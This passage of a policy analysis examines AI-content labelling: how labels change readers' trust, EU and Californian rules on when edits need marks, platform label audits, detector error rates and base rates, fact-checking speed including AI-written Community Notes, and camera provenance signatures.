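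There is little evidence on how the effects of labels differ between countries. Höltervennhoff and colleagues compared their American and European participants and found no difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Attitudes may vary more outside those regions. Altay and Gilardi report that in the five-country survey of label wording, Americans said they would feel negatively about people who post AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. A label that makes Americans doubt a headline might have no effect on Brazilians, or even make them trust it more. Almost none of these experiments took place in China, which has the broadest labelling rules.

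Familiarity with AI may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a short introduction to AI weakened the label's effect. The published averages imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction, but only about 0.08 among those who had. Results may therefore depend on when a study took place. This experiment dates from mid-2024, when only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT.

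### Labelling widely or narrowly

If a label lowers belief in true and false posts equally, it can widen the gap between them only by landing more often on false ones. Take the invented count of 10,000 posts, of which 3,000 are AI-made, and apply the accuracy effects that Altay and Gilardi measured: 0.21 points for "AI-generated" and 0.58 for "false". Ignore any effect on posts without labels, and suppose that reviewers make no mistakes. The average ratings then change as follows:

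| What gets a label | Misleading posts | Other posts | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI post, when 5% of AI posts and 5% of other posts mislead | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Every AI post, when 15% of AI posts and 5% of other posts mislead | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| One in five misleading posts, with the word "false" | −0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |

When AI posts are no more misleading than others, labelling all of them does not change how well people tell true from false. When AI posts mislead three times as often, labelling all of them lowers belief in misleading posts as much as using reviewers who find only a fifth of the misleading posts, but it also makes the other posts somewhat less credible. For preventing deception, this favours using prominent labels narrowly and wording them to identify what is wrong. All the changes are small compared with the existing gap in readers' ratings,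 which were 1.32 points higher for true headlines than for false ones.

The table overstates the harm of wide labelling in one respect, because many posts make no factual claim. Nobody thinks the dragon is real, so a label can't reduce belief in it. Wide labelling harms people who use AI to say true things, such as a health service that illustrates a leaflet with an AI picture. It also harms readers who already lean towards doubt. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Pfänder and Altay's analysis of 67 papers, which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

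Narrow labelling can increase belief in falsehoods if it covers too few of them. If the implied-truth effect is a third as large as the effect of a warning, warnings have to cover more than about a quarter of false items before average belief in falsehoods falls. If reviewers reached only a fifth, people would believe slightly more false posts than before. They would also believe more true posts, so the gap between belief in true and false posts would still widen, but a regulator might struggle to present this as a success. Wide AI labelling makes it safer to infer that a picture without a label didn't come from an AI system, but it doesn't make the picture's caption more likely to be true.

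Widespread labelling might also make "AI-generated" as ordinary as a photographer's credit, and readers may then stop treating it as a warning. True reports with AI illustrations would lose little credibility, but fake pictures would also lose less than they do now. That could satisfy a government that wants people to know how content was made, but one that adopted labels to stop deception would need another measure.

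## How much AI use makes content AI-generated?

A compulsory label is either present or absent, but AI's part in a work can range from correcting a comma to writing every sentence. A yes-or-no label fits mixed authorship poorly, especially because readers who see "AI-generated" tend to assume that AI produced the whole work. Legislators need a threshold for requiring the label, and they have to decide what to measure before they can set one.

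### Four ways to measure a contribution

The obvious measure is the share of the words or pixels that AI produced, but that share depends on what one counts. If somebody asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in an 800-word article, the chatbot writes out all 800 words again, and perhaps 16 of them differ from the original. AI produced 100% of the words if one counts everything the chatbot wrote, or 2% if one counts only the words it changed.

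One could instead ask how far AI changed the meaning, or who made the main decisions, such as what to say and what to leave out. These measures often disagree:

| Work | Share that AI produced | AI's effect on the meaning | Who made the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate AI translation of a reporter's article | Every word | Very small | The reporter |
| Genuine footage of a politician with one AI-made swear word added | Under a second | Large | Whoever added the word |
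| An essay that a student writes herself, using an argument from a chatbot | None | Large | Largely the AI system |
| A picture that an artist accepts after rejecting 200 AI versions | Every pixel | Large | Largely the artist |

A threshold based on the share of content that AI produced would label the translation and miss the swear word. Who made the decisions is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by authorship, but a file contains little evidence of that. For example, nobody could tell from the student's essay where she got the argument.

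The fourth measure is who takes responsibility for the result. It isn't in the table because it doesn't depend on how the work was made. One publisher could take responsibility for all four items, or no one might. This measure is fairly easy to check but a poor guide to how much AI did.

### The EU's two tests

EU law sets no percentage threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, content that mixes AI output with human work counts as synthetic and can require a machine-readable mark. Two exceptions exclude many routine uses.

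One covers AI that assists with standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing stops being standard when it changes the content materially, in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The other exception covers AI that does not substantially alter what the user put in, or its meaning. Whether an alteration is substantial depends on the case, including the type of content. The guidelines give examples:

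| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting that goes beyond minor stylistic correction |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing a person or object, if this changes the meaning |

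In these examples, the need for a mark depends mostly on whether AI changes the meaning, not on how much of the text it produces. A translation needs no mark, even though every word is replaced. A summary does need one, presumably because omissions can change what a reader takes from the text, and this applies even though the summary could consist largely of the author's own sentences.

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission (2026) required marks on translations, blurred faces, obscured backgrounds and colourised photographs, but by 20 July it had exempted all four. Either position is defensible. A colourised photograph shows colours that no camera recorded, so a grey uniform may come out blue, but most viewers learn the same thing from the picture either way. Companies will probably disagree about what "substantially alter" means, since the Commission itself read it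 in opposite ways within about two months.

It is still unclear whether a change of style alone requires a mark. Under the general test it does, but the example of a rewrite that needs a mark mentions changes to "style, structure and meaning". If AI made a dry report of a council meeting chatty without changing any facts, the result would need a mark under the general test but might not need one going by the example.

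Providers of general-purpose chatbots face a further difficulty because the exceptions apply to individual outputs. The same chatbot must mark a summary but can leave a corrected letter unmarked. The provider can try to distinguish the two by judging each request, or it can mark everything. If it marks everything, detection software will report a text as AI-made even when the writer only wanted her commas fixed. Marking everything is cheaper, and the guidelines don't appear to forbid it.

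The rules for visible labels similarly allow small edits to images, audio and video. For example, using AI to remove a passer-by from the background of a photograph may be too minor to make it a deep fake. The rule for text has no matching list of exempt edits. The Commission gives a translation as an example of text that needs no visible label because a person reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation about a matter of public interest may need a visible label, even though it needs no hidden mark.

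### California's list of routine edits

California approaches minor edits by naming them. In the June 2026 version of SB 1000, the bill that rewrote the AI Transparency Act, a "minor modification" meant a change to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, or removing noise, according to the California Legislature's analysis. On a literal reading, this list and the EU's tests give different results for some common edits:

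| Edit made with AI | Mark needed in the EU? | Mark needed under California's June list? |
|---|---|---|
| Slight sharpening | No | No |
| Cropping a photograph so that an armed man disappears | Probably, since only minor cropping is exempt | No |
| Darkening a person's skin | Yes | Perhaps not, as a change of colour |
| Removing a dust spot | No | Yes |
| Blurring a bystander's face | No | Yes |

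California's approach is easier to build into software, because a program can record that it cropped a picture but may not be able to determine how the crop changed the picture's meaning. But this approach exempts some edits that could badly mislead people and labels others that could hardly mislead anyone. The EU's tests are more closely tied to whether an edit misleads people, but somebody has to interpret them, perhaps millions of times a day.

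### "Fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

If a single threshold is hard to draw, a label with two levels might help. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues took this approach in the EU's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in December 2025. They asked companies that signed the Code to sort deep fakes and public-interest text into two categories and show the category in the label.

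"Fully AI-generated" meant content that a system produced autonomously, without authentic human-made material. "AI-assisted" meant mixed work in which AI affected something important, such as meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. Examples of assistance included face replacement, AI summaries of human writing, beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, and noise removal if it makes an interviewee seem to be somewhere else.

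A deeper problem than the draft's breadth was that its categories measured how much of the work AI had done. Bontcheva and colleagues wanted them to show the "granularity of the deceitful elements", and wanted a future icon to distinguish "different degrees of deceitful content". But the draft would have labelled a politician's face on a real criminal's body "AI-assisted" and an entirely synthetic but accurate reconstruction of a volcanic eruption "fully AI-generated". Anyone who read the labels as degrees of deceit would have trusted the face swap more than the reconstruction.

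The second draft, in March 2026, "completely removed" the distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), which presented the new approach as simpler and more flexible. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made measures voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. They didn't mention the categories by name, but the explanation fits, because the Act requires deployers to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", and they can do that without specifying which.

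*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, an AI Central newsletter article from the same month, gives a less charitable explanation, that the drafters had tried and failed to define the scheme's most important boundary. It compares a photographer who removes a power line with a propagandist who invents a picture of a politician, and objects that companies had no criteria for telling such cases apart. That objection was fair in March. The July guidelines partly answer it, since removing a power line from a landscape usually doesn't change the picture's meaning. They help less with the article's other example, a journalist who asks AI to restructure a paragraph.

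The final Code, published in June, doesn't require deployers to classify anything, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary. The distinction survives in a set of optional icons. Philip Lee, another law firm, describes their uses:

| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | AI was involved, or the deployer adds its own wording | "Voices generated with", followed by the icon |
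| Fully AI-generated | No human-made elements and no human editorial control, apart from prompting | An AI video of a fictional event |
| Partially AI-modified | AI altered existing human-made content | A photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished |

Freshfields reports that in user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better with a word such as "modified" beside them, though people who notice an icon may still misjudge the content. According to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, using an icon doesn't by itself prove that a deployer has complied with the law. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has made its own pair of icons in Slovenian, for "AI created" and "AI modified" (*A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*).

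Even with three icons, some work is hard to label. Suppose a director makes a short film from 300 AI clips after rejecting several thousand others. No human filmed any of it, so "partially modified" is wrong, but the director controlled the edit throughout, so "fully AI-generated" is also wrong. She can use the basic icon, but viewers would learn only that AI was involved.

### How Meta's label changed

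Meta had run into the same problem in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on lightly edited photographs. Meta added the label when it found standard signals of AI use in a file or when the person posting declared it. Some photo-editing programs add these signals even after a tiny repair. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, suspected that a cropping tool had triggered the label on his photograph of a basketball game.

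In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was less insulting to photographers but also less informative, since it could appear on both a retouched photograph and an invented one. In September, Meta kept the label visible on content that AI had generated but moved it into a menu for content that AI had only edited. That change would cause Souza less trouble over his picture. But a face swap on a real photograph is also an edit, so its label would be in the menu too, where people who have no reason to look are unlikely to see it.

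Other large platforms, including TikTok, place more weight on the effect of an edit. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic content that they generated or meaningfully altered, but it exempts beauty filters, colour adjustment and AI help with a script. China's three grades of notice depend on how strong the evidence of AI generation is, so a photograph with a small AI repair can get the most confident notice if its metadata identifies it as AI-generated.

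### Source codes and the cost of honesty

News and photography organisations already have a more detailed scheme. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, keeps a list of "digital source type" codes that software can write into a file's metadata. There are separate codes for a picture captured by a digital camera, one created with generative AI, one edited with generative AI, and a composite made entirely from real captures. The composite code would describe the handmade picture of the burning parliament, which no AI label covers.

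The codes record the kind of process used but not the amount of AI use. That avoids arguments about percentages, but a photo edited with AI gets the same code whether someone removed a dust spot or added a rioting crowd. A platform that wants to treat these edits differently needs a record of what changed or a copy of the original. The codes are still a better basis for a label than "AI" alone, because a platform can turn "edited with generative AI" into a plain sentence that is true of both pictures.

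More precise wording might also be fairer to people who use AI lightly, as the milder effect of "AI-enhanced" in the Copenhagen experiments suggests. But *The transparency dilemma* by Schilke and Reimann (2025) reports thirteen experiments, involving professors, analysts, managers, designers and others, in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't. The loss of trust persisted when the researchers varied the framing of the disclosure and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

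These experiments mostly concerned trust in a person at work, so they don't show how readers would treat a label on a news photograph. They also help explain why a voluntary scheme may fail. Being exposed damages trust more than disclosing AI use does, but people who expect to escape detection still do best by staying silent.

A graded scheme also gives companies an incentive to game the labels. If "fully AI-generated" reduces trust more than "AI-assisted", a company can add two human-written sentences to an AI article and claim the milder label. A minimum human share would prevent the crudest version of this, but it would again require someone to count words.

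### One article in six steps

Suppose a town council votes to consult residents on closing a library. A reporter for a local news site covers the meeting with some help from AI. The table shows what labelling would be required if the site published the text after each step, assuming nobody reviews it before the last step.

| Step | EU machine-readable mark | EU visible label | Deception-based rule |
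|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reporter takes notes | None | None | None |
| 2. AI turns the notes into a 120-word outline | Probably none, because the text is so short | Due | None |
| 3. The reporter writes 800 words from the outline | None | Probably none | None |
| 4. AI corrects the grammar, changing 16 words | None | Probably none | None |
| 5. AI rewrites 560 words and changes "consult on closing" to "close" | Due | Due | Label due |
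| 6. An editor checks the facts and corrects the mistake | Still due on the AI's output | None, if somebody holds editorial responsibility | None |

The outline doesn't need a watermark because it is too short. According to Freshfields, the final Code requires watermarks on free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, which are the word fragments that language models process. The outline's 120 English words come to about 160 tokens.

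Step 3 is the hardest case for any rule based on how content was made. If the reporter thought the new parking charges were the main news, but the outline put the library first, then AI made the most important decision about the article without writing any of its words. The visible-label rule covers text that AI "generates or manipulates", which probably excludes a human draft based on an AI outline. Even if the law did cover such a draft, only the reporter would know that AI had produced the outline.

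AI wrote about 70% of the words in the finished article. The editor changed two or three words, which were the ones that mattered most to people who use the library. A rule based on the share of AI-written text would require a label on the article, but the EU's rule for text doesn't, because a person has checked it and someone is responsible for it.

The order of the steps also matters. If the editor had checked the article before the AI rewrite, the site would have to label it, because a substantive AI change after approval cancels the exemption. This is sensible, since the rewrite introduced the mistake. But outsiders may struggle to find out whether the review came before or after the rewrite. According to Freshfields, the Code requires publishers to document their review arrangements but not to record each review.

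In this version of the story, the EU's visible label and a deception-based label coincide from step 3 onwards, but they would not if the details changed. If the reporter had misheard the vote herself, her draft would have been false from step 3, and a deception-based rule would have required a label even though the EU would not. If the AI rewrite had been accurate, the unreviewed article would still have needed a label in the EU, though not under a deception-based rule.

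### Does a deception-based rule avoid the problem?

Supporters of deception-based rules can claim an advantage here. Applying their rule to the library story requires deciding only whether the article is misleading, not how much AI contributed. The answer at step 5 would be the same if a tired colleague had done the rewrite.

This works well when readers care only about the facts, but sometimes they also care who wrote the words. Suppose a hospital bans evening visits, and a campaign group publishes a widow's account of her husband's last week there. She gave a chatbot the facts in a few lines, and it wrote 900 moving words in the first person. She read them and agreed that everything was true. Readers who assume she wrote the account herself are wrong, and some might feel cheated if they found out.

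If the chatbot invented a detail, such as the second cup she still puts out every morning, the account contains a false claim and the case is easy. If it invented nothing, anyone applying a deception-based rule has to decide whether readers' mistake about who wrote the account counts as deception. It probably should if they rely on the words as evidence of what she felt. But the rule still needs a threshold for how much help is too much, because correcting her spelling wouldn't mislead anyone about her feelings, while writing the whole account from three lines might.

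Mixed authorship is therefore a problem only where authorship matters to the audience, as it does with a testimony, an apology or a student's essay, but not with a storm warning. The audience's reason for caring also helps determine how to measure AI use. A teacher wants to know who did the reasoning, so an AI outline matters more than AI grammar correction. Readers of the widow's account want to know whose memories and feelings they are reading about, so they might accept a lot of AI help with the sentences.

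A consistent deception-based rule would also have to cover human ghostwriters, who can mislead readers about authorship in the same way. Few people would want a compulsory label on every politician's speech, partly because most listeners already know about speechwriters. Audience expectations therefore affect what the rule covers. If people came to assume that campaign groups use AI to write personal stories, the widow's account would mislead fewer of them, and the case for a compulsory label would weaken.

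Under EU law, whether the widow's account needs a label does not depend on who readers believe wrote it. The text concerns public health, so the campaign group must label it unless a member of staff checks the facts and the group takes editorial responsibility. If both happen, the account needs no label, and readers will go on thinking she wrote it. If the group used AI to clone her voice and published a recording of the same words, the recording would probably be a deep fake and need a label, however carefully somebody had checked the facts.

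## Can AI use or deception be identified reliably enough?

A reader of the widow's account can't tell from the page whether a chatbot wrote it, or whether her husband's last week went as she describes. A method-based rule requires evidence of how a file was made, while a deception-based rule requires evidence of what is true and what an audience will believe. Marks that AI companies add are good evidence of AI use, but they are often lost. Software that looks for AI use in unmarked files makes more mistakes. Fact-checkers are fairly accurate, but they are slow and check only some of the posts that need it.

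### Marks added at the source

No single marking technique currently meets all four of the AI Act's requirements, according to the EU's Code of Practice, as summarised by the law firm Jones Day in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). The Act requires marks to be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable (meaning that different companies' tools can work together).

Companies that sign the Code must therefore usually apply at least two layers of marking. For a picture, these would normally be metadata and a watermark. Freshfields explains that the metadata must carry a digital signature and a time stamp. The Code doesn't name a technology for this, but IPTC (2026), the news standards body, thinks only C2PA fits the description.

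One layer is enough for an AI system built into a closed physical product, and for free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, because such text can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. A text watermark typically works by slightly favouring some words over others, and a detector needs a fairly long passage to find the pattern. Ordinary editing can weaken the pattern. The law firm PLMJ gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example of a less reliable mechanism, so the single layer protecting text is weak.

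Signatories must also preserve, where feasible, the metadata marks on content that people feed into their systems. Their detection tools must be free in principle, although small providers may charge for unusually heavy use. Fact-checkers, journalists and independent researchers always get free access.

The Code also requires signatories to make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories can use a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content, share one detector, or use another equally effective solution.

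It is also unclear how well the marks will work. Tech Policy Press reports that no widely accepted benchmarks exist, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. Early figures on how well a watermark survives will therefore tend to come from the company that made it.

### What platforms do with the marks

Ordinary sharing can remove a mark, and platforms are partly responsible. The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of a test in which the Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, on eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube showed any sign that AI had made the video.

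Larger audits have found that labelling is patchy but improving. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled 169 (33%) of the 516 AI-made posts it had put on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items Indicator posted there, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

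Some of these failures look fixable. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026). But Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta AI marked AI use with an IPTC metadata code and did not appear to add C2PA records. Requiring AI companies to write, and platforms to read, the same standards should catch many such cases.

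The audits were also a fairly easy test, because the content came from large companies that had promised to mark it. Platforms do worse on the content that concerns legislators most. One audit found labels on 33% of deepfakes, and another found them on 16.5% of misleading AI posts. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok search results. Its Instagram figure was 23%, but from only 13 posts. Most of this evidence predates the EU's duties, so it measures what voluntary marking achieved.

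### Asking people to declare AI use

When a file has no mark, a platform can ask the person posting it whether they used AI. Honest people may answer, but advertisers apparently rarely disclose it. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, and only two carried a disclosure. The company has an interest in finding a problem, and some of its flags may be wrong, but even if half were, the disclosure rate would be about 0.1%.

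On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). To find these users, Instagram has to detect the AI content they didn't declare. It concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and creators can ask for a review.

*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is testing automatic labels that explain how someone used AI in a post. The detail should make a wrong label easier to dispute, since "AI altered the background" is more specific than "made with AI".

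### The detector score that fell from 91% to 55%

Detectors look for statistical traces of AI in the content itself, so they don't need a mark or disclosure by the creator. OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on genuine images partly edited with AI. The figures appear to come from *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026), but there both are for partly edited photographs.

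Nebioglu and colleagues tested a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, on genuine photographs and on copies in which AI had replaced one area. AI editing software often reprocesses the whole picture, which leaves faint traces even where nothing has visibly changed. Hive did well on pictures with these traces. It did badly when the untouched areas kept their original pixels:

| | Traces across the whole picture | Untouched areas keep their original pixels |
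|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures caught | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Genuine photographs wrongly flagged | About 0.6% | About 0.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.4% | 54.8% |

Half of the pictures were genuine, so overall accuracy is the average of the share of edits caught and the share of genuine photographs cleared. In the last column, Hive's accuracy is (10.2 + 99.4) / 2 = 54.8. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing because Hive missed about nine out of ten edited pictures, even though it cleared nearly every genuine one.

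A second commercial detector, Sightengine, fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, and the accuracy of 153 human participants fell from 63.8% to 56.2%. Some widely used editing tools already keep the original pixels outside the edited area, so a detector can fail even when nobody is trying to fool it.

According to Nebioglu and colleagues, most detectors respond to traces of processing rather than to content that AI invented. One research detector flagged about nine in ten genuine photographs as fake after they had passed through part of an AI image generator, even though this added no new content. So a detector might clear a photograph with an AI-made rioting crowd and flag one that AI software had only reprocessed.

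In *Can VLMs Detect and Localize Fine-Grained AI-Edited Images?* (2025), the detector Hive identified 55 of 100 partly edited images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that a different detector did better on fully generated images than on partly edited ones. Detectors also do worse on images from unfamiliar AI models, with OCPL reporting losses of up to 40 percentage points.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

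Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Most people would call that a good detector. The table shows what happens when a platform runs it on two invented sets of 10,000 posts:

| AI posts | Other posts | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the second, however, it has only 100 AI posts to find and 9,900 chances to make a false accusation. A small percentage of a very large group can easily outnumber a large percentage of a very small one. If *a* is the share of posts that are AI-made, the share of flags that are right is

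$$\frac{0.9a}{0.9a + 0.02(1-a)}.$$

This falls below half when AI posts make up less than about 2.2% of the total.

The real share of AI content varies widely. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, estimated that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*). Kapwing, a video-tool company, classed 59% of the videos recommended to a new TikTok account as "AI slop" (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*). At rates like these, nearly all of the invented detector's flags would be right. But among posts on X about the 2024 US election, one estimate put AI's share of texts at about 1%, the share in the second row of the table.

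Partly edited photographs are even harder to identify. If 100 of 10,000 photographs had edits of the kind that Hive mostly missed, a detector with Hive's rates would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 60 genuine photographs.

A platform can reduce wrong flags by acting only when the detector is very confident. If a stricter setting caught 60% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the platform would correctly flag 60 posts in the second set and wrongly flag about 10. It would miss 40 AI posts instead of 10, but missing more seems better than wrongly flagging more when the label is a public accusation of using AI.

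The same arithmetic applies to deception. In the Science Feedback sample, about 1% of LinkedIn posts were misleading. If reviewers checked every post there and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones, most of their warnings would be wrong. In practice, fact-checkers start with posts that already look suspicious, and a higher share of those are misleading.

### How well professional fact-checkers do

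Fact-checking a story can take hours. *Specious Sites* (2023) compared fact-checks that three organisations published in 2022 with stories spreading across unreliable news sites. Fact-checkers often dealt with a story when it was most popular, but not when it had just begun to spread. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) similarly found that a substantial share of posts about false stories appeared before the first fact-check. Other misinformation was never fact-checked.

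Professional fact-checking organisations usually agree when they check the same claim, according to *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023). But only 11.7% of the fact-checks in *Lost in translation* (2023) examined a claim that somebody had already checked. High agreement on those claims may not carry over to obscure or ambiguous ones.

Many claims don't suit a one-word verdict. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study based on interviews with fact-checkers, reports that most misinformation claims are neither simply true nor simply false. Some organisations, including Full Fact, therefore publish verdicts of a sentence or more. A law that required the label "false" would depend on fact-checkers giving one-word verdicts, which some have deliberately stopped doing.

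### Notes written by crowds and by AI

Community Notes lets thousands of volunteers share the work, but notes still arrive late. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts got their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days.

Part of the delay comes from writing the note and part from waiting for other users to rate it. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the note, depending on the type of post, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for the verdict. The samples differ, but writing seems to have become faster while rating has barely changed.

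Roughly 80% of a post's engagement has typically happened by the time a note appears, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which somebody proposes one. Some of those posts presumably didn't need a note, so the 91% isn't a failure rate.

Crowd fact-checking is stronger on accuracy. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* compared the crowd's verdicts with professional fact-checks that other users had linked to. The two agreed on 80.2% of the posts that both covered, and agreement was much higher on misleading posts than on sound ones.

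AI now writes many of the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of X's team, describes a system that has accepted AI-written proposals since September 2025. People still decide which notes to show. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in about a year, with help from AI writers. In June 2026, the team's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown, and 42% of posts with a shown note had only AI-written ones.

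Even so, AI writers usually have to wait for users to question a post. Half of the posts in the largest feed available to AI writers were more than three hours old when they entered it. AI has eased the shortage of writers, but a note also needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and raters are still in short supply. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%.

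The best independent test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which compared 1,614 notes their AI writer published on X with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably in part because the AI notes went up later and received fewer ratings.

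The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which are the posts AI labels are meant for. A writer can cite a medical authority against a false health claim, but there may be no such authority on whether a stranger's video is real.

These results weaken the objection that checking for deception can't be done at scale. The objection about timing remains, because most people who see a misleading post still see it before its note appears.

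### What people can judge before publication

A picture editor about to publish an AI illustration has most of the evidence she needs to judge whether readers will take it for a photograph. She has the picture and the caption, and she knows that AI made it and roughly who her readers are. She may still misjudge, especially if somebody later copies the picture without its caption.

Judging whether a claim is false often requires facts that nobody has yet. Suppose a post at 9:10 says a dam has burst, and engineers don't reach the dam until 11:00. A reviewer who labelled the post "false" at 9:15 would be guessing.

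The main practical strength of the EU's deep-fake test is that people can generally judge how realistic content is before publication, while they often can't judge whether it is true until later. There are exceptions, such as a post giving the wrong date for an election, which a reviewer can check at once.

### Marking genuine camera footage

People who want to deceive will look for tools that leave no mark, so it may be better to mark genuine footage. Cameras can sign each picture as they take it. Sony and Nikon belong to the C2PA group, according to the AI Incident Database. From 2028, California will require new cameras to offer provenance data.

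A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular kind of device recorded the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the camera's clock was right, the signature also shows when the file was recorded, which would expose the old flood photo.

A camera's signature doesn't show that the scene was what it seemed. A camera will sign a photo of a staged street fight or a close-up of a picture on a wall. It can't record what happened outside the frame or check a caption added later. Phones also merge exposures and sharpen faces automatically, so somebody has to decide how much processing a photo can have and still count as genuine.

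A missing signature proves even less. Most cameras now in use don't sign their files, and platforms that discard the record from an AI video may well discard the record from a camera too. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read such data but sometimes use it only internally. People may also have good reasons to switch signing off. Someone who films police violence, for example, may not want the file to reveal when she was there and what device she used.

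### Real recordings dismissed as AI

A guilty person can benefit by dismissing a real recording as AI-made, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Indicator lists people dismissing real images as synthetic among current problems with AI content, but gives no figures. In the Chinese rumour cases, a man falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-made. In the experiments with wrong labels, people believed a genuine photograph less when it was labelled AI-generated. This is good evidence that false accusations happen and can work, but it doesn't show how common they are.

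Detectors can make the problem worse. In the invented set with 100 AI posts, 198 posts made without AI would get an AI flag, and anyone embarrassed by one of those posts could cite the flag as evidence that AI made it. A clean result from a detector that misses nine out of ten partial edits also can't rule out a claim that AI altered a recording.

Community Notes is poorly suited to confirming that genuine content is real. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that such notes can't get the "Helpful" status that X requires before showing a note. If thousands of people wrongly call a genuine video fake, a note can correct their posts, but it can't appear under the video itself to confirm that it is real.

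Signed footage would be most useful when someone is accused of faking a real video. A journalist could produce the original signed file and let anyone check it, but a bystander whose old phone can't sign footage couldn't. Her best evidence might be a stranger's recording of the same event.
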